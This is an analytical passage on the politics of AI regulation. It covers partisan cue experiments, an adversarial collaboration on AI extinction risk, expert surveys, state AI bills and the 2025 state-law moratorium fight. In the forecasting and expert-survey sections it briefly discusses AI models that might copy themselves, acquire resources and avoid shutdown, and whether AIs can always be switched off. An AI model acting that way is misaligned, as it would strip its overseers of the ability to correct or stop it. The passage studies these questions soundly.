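People also respond to the other party's positions. Hertz (2021), in *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?*, replicated an experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and found that partisans changed their policy preferences in response to leaders of both parties. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. Support fell when respondents heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favored it. But these respondents were also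 more likely to look for additional information, which suggests that their loyalty wasn't blind.

A single experiment may also miss effects that build up over years. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, a 2026 preprint, found that corrective information made vaccines seem less harmful only when it came from someone in the respondent's own party, and that Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The preprint attributes the parties' differences over vaccines mostly to years of messages from their leaders, and less to differences in how their supporters handle information. If AI follows the same course, an experiment run today would understate the influence party leaders could eventually have.

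### The missing experiment on AI

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that attached a party's or politician's name to an AI policy. Early AI policy lacked established partisan cues, as *How new issues become polarized* points out, so for some years researchers had little to test. That is no longer a good reason for the lack of experiments, because Trump's position on state AI laws is well known.

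The closest study is *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered online experiment scheduled to run from August 21 to November 1, 2026. Participants say what they expect AI to do, and some then reflect on their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. They also give their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The experiment could show whether thinking of themselves as workers makes people care more about retraining, but not whether they would support a retraining bill because Trump did. Another experiment, with 2,142 Americans in 2025, varied whether a scientist or a journalist described AI's effect on the environment, but neither messenger represented a party.

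A test with party labels would be easy to design, because Republicans disagree in public about preemption. Every respondent would read the same neutral description of a bill to override state AI laws. One group would see no names, a second would learn that Trump supports such bills, and a third would learn that Hawley opposes them. If Trump's name raises Republican support for the bill and Hawley's lowers it, their leaders are shaping their views. If Republican support is the same in all three groups, they probably had a view already or don't much care what either man thinks. Democrats would read the same versions, which would show whether Trump's support alone turns them against the bill.

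Two additions would help separate trust from loyalty. The researchers could ask all participants what they think the bill would do, to see whether the names change those beliefs, as in Cohen's fourth study. They could also add a group that hears from Jay Obernolte, described as a Republican who works on the text of AI bills. Someone who wants expert guidance should give Obernolte's opinion considerable weight, while someone who wants to stand with the party should care more about Trump's.

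The experiment would need a lot of people. A standard formula gives the number of respondents in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

In this formula, p is the share who support the bill and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If half of respondents are in favor and the difference is 5 points, n is 1,568 per group, so a study with three groups in each of two parties would need about 9,400 people. A difference of 10 points would need only 392 per group, but the news-article study suggests that realistic cues may not have effects that large.

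### Changing the argument instead

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested arguments on politicians before the parties had settled positions on AI. Together with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, as they describe in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Some emails contained a story about AI, others contained expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email presented AI as a matter of ethics or of technological competition. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, according to The Living Library, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

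The researchers counted how many offices clicked on links to further material or signed up for a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two is too small to conclude that stories work better. These increases are relative, so in a hypothetical case where 10 of every 100 offices responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

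The finding is a little discouraging for technical experts who hope to guide AI policy, since a good anecdote worked just as well. It also shows that many offices would take in information from an outside group on a subject where their party had not yet taken a position. But a click is a modest outcome, since it may come from a curious aide and doesn't show how the legislator would vote.

The AI ethics camp complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or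 lost jobs. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, so any sizable effect should have shown up. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as concluding that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But the experiments address only part of the ethics camp's complaint, because talk of extinction might still crowd out other subjects in Congress, newsrooms or foundation budgets. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee has limited time for hearings, and one on rogue AI might take the place of one on biased hiring software.

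Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom." *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post from the side worried about extinction, called that phrase "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the finding, on the grounds that any bias Hoes had would have pushed the other way. The post's writer believed a result from someone whose side they disliked, which the group identity explanation wouldn't lead one to expect, though it helped that the result was welcome.

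Even if warnings about extinction don't distract people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they have failed to produce lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work in advocacy communications, so they have a professional interest in the idea that better messages would help, but also in finding out which messages work. Their conclusion suits the safety advocates who hope to use everyday worries to get people concerned about extinction.

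### Two months of argument

A 2022 forecasting tournament left AI experts and skilled general forecasters far apart on the danger from AI, and some critics thought the two sides hadn't engaged with each other properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a later adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

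The new project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and the other two were subject experts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the others were found through the wider EA community. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

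The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to that question and some related ones.

| Question | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
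| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms humans at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the worried participants and the skeptics barely narrowed, and only part of the small change came from argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates for substantive reasons, and four lowered theirs.

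Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause. At the end, each side could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately, and most participants said they were satisfied with the other group, although moderators had to step in a few times when the discussion became combative. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, noticed an important omission. The skeptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

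The skeptics think extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, which they consider unlikely. They expect the world to change slowly, and they distrust untested theoretical arguments. The worried group trusts such arguments more. It starts from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something smarter.

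The table also shows that "skeptic" is a slightly misleading name, since the skeptics forecast a 30% chance of terrible harm within a thousand years. Several of them said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high. If the two groups had been drafting a bill, they might have agreed on much of it.

### Beliefs or groups?

People who start far apart can stay far apart, or move further apart, while reasoning well, so talking for two months without converging doesn't necessarily mean they are defending their tribes. Suppose both sides learn something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A starting estimate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 3, or 77%. An estimate of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, which become 10 to 999, or about 1%. Both sides have responded to the evidence in the same way, and the gap between them has grown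 from 25 points to 76.

One of the most useful questions the project's participants found was whether, by 2030, independent testers would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A worried participant with the alias Yael would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 22.9% to 30.5% if the answer was yes and lower it to 19.4% if it was no. Blake, a skeptic, would barely move from 0.2% either way. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, mainly by reassuring Yael if the abilities failed to appear. If the testers did find those abilities, Yael and Blake would end up further apart.

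The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance that the testers would find such abilities. These answers are consistent, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. That possibility alone would put the estimate above 0.1%.

Forecasts about earlier dates partly test whose assumptions were better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups were too cautious, but the experts were closer. A forecaster who underestimates AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

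The best evidence that groups matter comes from whom the participants trusted. The median skeptic's most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. The worried group's second most informative question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question said such a change wouldn't affect their own view at all.

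Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly about information. People expect that if someone whose reasoning they respect changes her mind, she has probably learned something. That seems right, and it is different from fear of losing friends. But people's choice of whom to respect can settle a large part of the question in advance. If the people someone respects are also her colleagues, friends and funders, an outsider can't easily tell whether she is learning from them or conforming to them.

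Another comment on the institute's summary suggested checking whether worried people rely on long theoretical arguments about many subjects or only about AI. If they do so about many subjects, they have a different way of thinking, which may be right or wrong, but if they do so only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. A third commenter defended the worried group, arguing that anyone who predicts something that has never happened has to explain why the past is a poor guide, which takes a longer argument than saying the past will continue. The first commenter replied that the worried group also had more to lose by changing its mind, because people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster who raised an estimate to 2% would lose very little.

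None of this shows that people in the AI debate are especially stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects in other fields. Asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but nobody can run one to test predictions about the year 2100.

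### What divides the experts

The 22 forecasters were a hand-picked group, so AI researchers in general may not divide along the same lines. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to behave like an agent that develops its own drives, including self-preservation.

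The answers also varied with people's jobs. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
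| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters are not sharply opposed. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because those figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Industry staff, who might seem to have the most to lose from caution, were the least likely to say that safety work wastes time.

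Field favors the explanation that many skeptics don't know the research. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

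This evidence is weaker than Field makes it sound. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared). The causation could also run the other way, because someone who is already worried about AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence. And safety researchers will know the term because it is part of their field's vocabulary.

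Field ran one experiment, and it doesn't support his explanation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also can't teach someone a subject in depth. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration had far more time to learn the arguments, and they didn't converge either.

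The sample came partly from Field's own network. About one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, so their averages are based on roughly ten people, many of whom probably knew one another. Field also surveyed everyone only once, so his data can't show whether people become worried before or after they join the safety field. Answering that would require surveying the same researchers before and after they chose their jobs.

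## What legislators say and how they vote

Legislators usually vote on bills in public, so their positions are easier to check than voters' positions. Anonymous surveys of legislators also help, because respondents don't have to satisfy a party leader or a donor.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI, as a follow-up to the Schiffs' email experiment. *How new issues become polarized* reports that 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. There were about 43 Democrats, so one Democrat's answer could change the Democratic percentage by more than two points.

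Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) thought AI needed careful management, though that is a hard position to oppose.

The parties disagreed about what kind of regulation they wanted. Among Democrats, 67% wanted formal government regulation and 33% preferred looser oversight, such as monitoring and incentives. Among Republicans, 38% wanted formal regulation, 53% looser oversight and 8% self-regulation by companies. Many Republicans who wanted to start "regulating" AI immediately must therefore have had something less than formal regulation in mind, so the 65% figure makes the parties look closer than they were.

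The researchers also asked about particular uses of AI. The table gives the share of each party who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized recommendations, for example on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The large gaps are on policing and weapons, which Republicans and Democrats were already arguing about before AI was involved. They gave similar answers on newer subjects such as self-driving cars. The researchers also looked for patterns across 12 of the survey questions. The main one, which accounted for 54% of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and was only weakly related to party.

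### How a bill becomes partisan

Jacobson and the Schiffs then followed five AI bills through three state legislatures. They identified four "partisan triggers," features of a bill or debate that can send legislators back to their party's usual side:

- the way sponsors define the problem
- the policy tool they choose, since a duty to notify people costs a business less than a duty to run tests
- the people who testify, because Republicans and Democrats listen to different witnesses
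- the existing policy area the bill falls into, which may come with old party divisions

| Bill | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents about algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from employers that let AI alone decide whom to interview in person | A small group of Republicans opposed |
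| Colorado, 2021 | Testing by insurers for discrimination in their algorithms | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill was originally about racial bias. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Chaney, and his allies argued that the algorithms could bias decisions about release. Another representative denied that such bias existed. A lobbyist for criminal defense lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said that the real unfairness was in the bail system the algorithms would help replace.

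Chaney then changed his argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight a program gave to any factor. The bill narrowly got out of committee, and Chaney dropped the requirement that developers show their tools to be free of bias. That left a transparency bill, which Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed unanimously.

Jeff Clayton, who runs the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, helped draft and amend the transparency bill. The group's members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the algorithms help courts do so. This alliance with civil libertarians closely resembles Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists, with the civil libertarians as the Baptists. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions,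 and legislators who had opposed the bill began to take an interest.

In Illinois, the policy tool seems to have mattered most. Employers had little objection to telling applicants about AI, and two witnesses from the Chamber of Commerce registered support for the 2019 bill. Two years later, some Republicans thought a new bill's requirement to report applicants' race was too great a burden on small businesses, although the bill had no enforcement provisions. Democrats had doubts about the 2019 law. Representative Flowers argued that simply notifying applicants might give employers cover to use discriminatory software.

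The two Colorado bills, one on insurance and one on facial recognition, came a year apart. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The debate over the facial recognition bill was different at every stage. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans who had loudly fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

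Jacobson and the Schiffs call one of the sponsors' tactics "subsystem shopping." A policy subsystem is an established area of policy, such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own regular participants and arguments. Because AI touches many of these areas, a sponsor can often choose which one a bill falls under. In Colorado, sponsors covered police and schools in the same bill, which made it less of a criminal justice bill. In Idaho, Chaney talked about government's use of technology in general.

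A Colorado Republican who opposed one bill and supported the other a year later probably hadn't changed philosophy. But the two bills differed in subject, witnesses and the businesses they affected, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the votes. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of party conflict. They warn that agreement on weak rules can be a "pseudo-consensus." Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step toward tougher rules, while Republicans may accept it to prevent them.

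### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report a larger survey, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. They questioned 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who expected AI's long-term impact to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

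Support for government regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the party gap from 32 points to 16. Support rose more among Republicans even though the president was a Democrat, so ChatGPT again seems a more likely cause than party leaders. The survey can't rule out other causes.

Officials from the two parties expected similar things from AI in most areas, such as more surveillance and misinformation. They differed more on how to respond. Democrats were more likely to support almost every policy they were asked about, including higher corporate taxes, a stronger safety net and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. Their disagreement is about the role of government, so more evidence about AI's effects might not settle it.

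Of these officials, 57% thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

### Party splits in state votes

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32 roll-call votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They separated consumer protection bills from the rest, most of which promoted economic development. On consumer protection bills, their model put the chance of a yes vote at 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. On the other bills, they found no clear party difference.

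The 16-point gap is real, but most Republicans still voted yes. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, and the figures omit any that party leaders kept from one. Parinandi and colleagues found that voting on AI became more partisan over the four years and was more partisan than the average roll call by the end. That trend is less certain than the gap. The formula printed in the article, presumably a misprint, would give a straight party-line vote a score of zero.

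There appears to be no comparable roll-call study for 2025 or 2026, so the best substitute is sponsorship. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 AI measures that state legislators introduced in 2025. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans 84, and three were bipartisan. Bipartisan sponsorship is more common among bills that became law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found sponsors from both parties on 32% of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 and 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026. The shares drop to 11% and 7% when counting only the main sponsors, because much of the apparent bipartisanship comes from legislators who add their names to somebody else's bill.

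Many of the bills would also require little of anyone. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) classified about a quarter of state AI bills as purely procedural, meaning they set up task forces, studies or reports. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of bills about governing AI responsibly had passed by October 2025, compared with 15.5% of bills about transparency and trust. They suspect the governance bills pass more often because few people object to them.

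The parties have nevertheless moved toward some of the same subjects. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user. In the first half of 2026, 14 states did so, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control, though Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. Democratic states were still the ones passing laws on frontier models. States largely gave up on broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado cut back its own. That fits the earlier finding that bills about racial bias divide the parties, but the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs probably contributed too.

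### The state-law moratorium

The 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws was the largest test of whether Republicans in Congress would follow their leaders on AI. In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, wrote the ten-year moratorium into the party's budget bill, which the House passed 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterward that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill, though party leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium first.

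Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea. Bills that use the special budget procedure must concern spending or revenue, so the committee tied the moratorium to money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the text released on June 5 linked it to $500 million in new broadband funding. States that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI.

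Opposition from state Republicans grew quickly. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors, and together they made up a majority of the country's Republican governors. As Woolf reports, they endorsed Trump's bill and "American AI dominance" but rejected a provision that took away their power to protect citizens. More than 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress against the moratorium, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*.

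Among Republican senators, Hawley was one of the first to attack the proposal, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports two Republican objections, that their states already had AI rules worth keeping and that the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was concerned about her state's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had backed and which stops people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

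*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that over the final weekend in June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws that protected children and artists. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement." But critics pointed out that states could still lose the power to enforce the exempted laws if these put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage.

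On Monday night, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 after four o'clock on Tuesday morning, July 1. Cruz voted for it, though the moratorium was his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted against the amendment.

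### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The tally certainly overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium. All 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed it, and they needed only four Republicans to reach the majority required to remove it by amendment. Fifty-two of the 53 Republicans voted with them, 48 more than necessary. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the outcome to a "small rebellion" among Republicans.

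Once four Republicans had decided to oppose the moratorium, the others could not save it. A senator who supported it could vote to keep it and have opponents quote that vote in the next campaign, or join the majority without changing the outcome. Cruz evidently preferred to join the majority. He also said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had an interest in saying so, but the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked as if it might survive just hours before the vote.

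The vote shows that at least four Republicans opposed the moratorium, but not whether the true number was closer to four or to fifty. A vote on the compromise would have been much more informative, because either side might have won.

Leicht adds that the tech right did little to defend the moratorium. Its influence was greatest on subjects that few voters followed, and once the moratorium became prominent, defending it would have meant a public quarrel with other Republicans. The final vote is therefore an even weaker measure of what Republicans believed.

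Blackburn's reversal is more revealing than the tally. She rejected a deal that Trump liked and that protected her state's main AI law, so loyalty to him can't explain her decision. Bannon's intervention suggests that loyalty to another group of Trump supporters might explain it. She also objected on policy grounds, because she wanted Congress to pass protections for children before it blocked state laws. She may have been thinking of her career too, since in August she announced a run for governor of Tennessee, an office the moratorium would have weakened.

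### Later attempts at preemption

Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that Guthrie promised to keep working on preemption. When Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, the party split much as before. Weigel's (2025) *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who blamed Trump's unpopular AI policy on an adviser (he meant Sacks) whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base."

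After that attempt failed, Trump acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created the task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, which revived a threat that some Republican senators had disliked in June. But the order also listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data center infrastructure, the two subjects on which Republican voters and governors were most likely to resist.

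By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. The order may have deterred some states. Another explanation for part of the drop is the legislative calendar. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, note that Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana don't hold regular sessions in even-numbered years. Republican states also didn't retreat much more than Democratic ones. AI laws had passed in 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of states under full Democratic control.

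The administration's argument for preemption rests partly on the number of state laws. Sacks cited 1,200 bills and said the states were going in fifty directions. *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies (Hayden, 2026), reviews 276 AI-related laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025. Only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies or others that develop or use AI. Hayden concludes that the states have similar concerns, and he accepts a federal standard if Congress writes the preemption narrowly. He is a conservative arguing with a Republican White House, which makes it harder to dismiss his count as partisan. But the count doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a company may find 33 laws troublesome if a few of them are strict.

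Blackburn has since proposed her own compromise, which she named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would preempt some state laws but let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. In 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced a bill that would set national safety guidelines and preempt state rules for AI developers. These bills suggest that Congress is arguing more about what states would get in exchange for preemption than about whether to preempt their laws.

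### Where members of Congress stand

The party divide is much clearer in a 2026 count of legislators' views on AI than in the moratorium vote. For *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, NOTUS reporter Anusha Mathur sorted 256 senators and representatives by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

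This divide is stronger than the one pollsters find among voters, as Carmines and Stimson would expect at an early stage. But legislators' attitudes to AI predict their votes on preemption poorly. A Republican can be enthusiastic about AI and still want Texas to write its own laws. Mathur also admits that the sorting was subjective, and many members had said too little to classify.

When Mathur emailed members of Congress their classifications, worried aides to Democrats replied that "critical" was too simple, and a dozen of those Democrats ended up as "mixed." Representative Dave Min of California, who had warned of a possible "revolution" if politicians ignored the challenges of AI, sent a statement that also praised its "tremendous innovation." The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from "mixed" to "very positive."

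Republicans seemed comfortable with their party's reputation on AI, but many Democrats did not. Mathur's sources offer several reasons for the Democrats' discomfort, including the industry's campaign money and a sincere fear of falling behind China.

### Democrats against Democrats

State laws on frontier AI show this division more clearly, because Democrats wrote the bills, Democrats weakened them and Democratic governors decided what became law.

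Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. The California Senate first passed it by 32 to 1 in May 2024. That summer Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He objected that it covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

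A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. This law also singles out the largest models, so that can hardly have been his main objection. The obvious difference is the policy tool, since SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. The Illinois legislators who accepted notice but not reporting on race had made a similar distinction, though in Illinois the resistance came from Republicans.

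Party can't explain why Wiener and Newsom disagreed, and a simple explanation based on incentives doesn't work well either. Wiener and Pelosi disagreed even though both represented San Francisco and might have been expected to protect its AI companies. As governor, though, Newsom had to consider the whole state's economy and tax revenue. Denford and colleagues found that AI bills often fail to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, and they suggest that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to slow the bills down. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but SB 1047 would be a good example.

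New York's RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Manhattan Democrat Alex Bores, had a similar history. As Hayden describes it, the act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and forbids them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which can mean 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul, another Democrat, signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

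Brennen and colleagues think the push for a federal moratorium helped start several efforts of this kind in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. If so, Republicans in Washington helped bring about some of the laws they wanted to prevent. But the moratorium can't have prompted the RAISE Act, which Bores introduced in March 2025, two months before House Republicans put the moratorium in their budget bill. It may have helped the RAISE Act pass.

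The loudest attack on Bores also came partly from a fellow Democrat. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Chuck Schumer, accused him of doing the bidding of effective altruists, the same accusation Sacks had made against Anthropic. Bores said the group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman."

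Other Democratic states have taken different approaches. By July 2026, Illinois legislators had passed a frontier safety bill with yearly outside audits, the kind of requirement California had dropped. Connecticut enacted only protections for whistleblowers at frontier companies. Audits may have been easier to pass in Illinois because no leading developer has its headquarters there, though the same is true of Connecticut.

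## Campaign money and financial interests

Bores's run for Congress became the most expensive AI contest of the 2026 elections, and each side accused the other of being bought. That is the incentives explanation in its simplest form. If it is right, how donors earn their money should predict which rules they ask for, and politicians who benefit from the donors' spending should move toward the donors' views.

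### Who paid

Leading the Future wants one federal framework in place of stricter state laws. It launched in August 2025 under Democratic operative Josh Vlasto and Republican operative Zac Moffatt. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million, according to Federal Election Commission filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The four supplied more than 99% of the $75.5 million the lead committee had raised by March 31.

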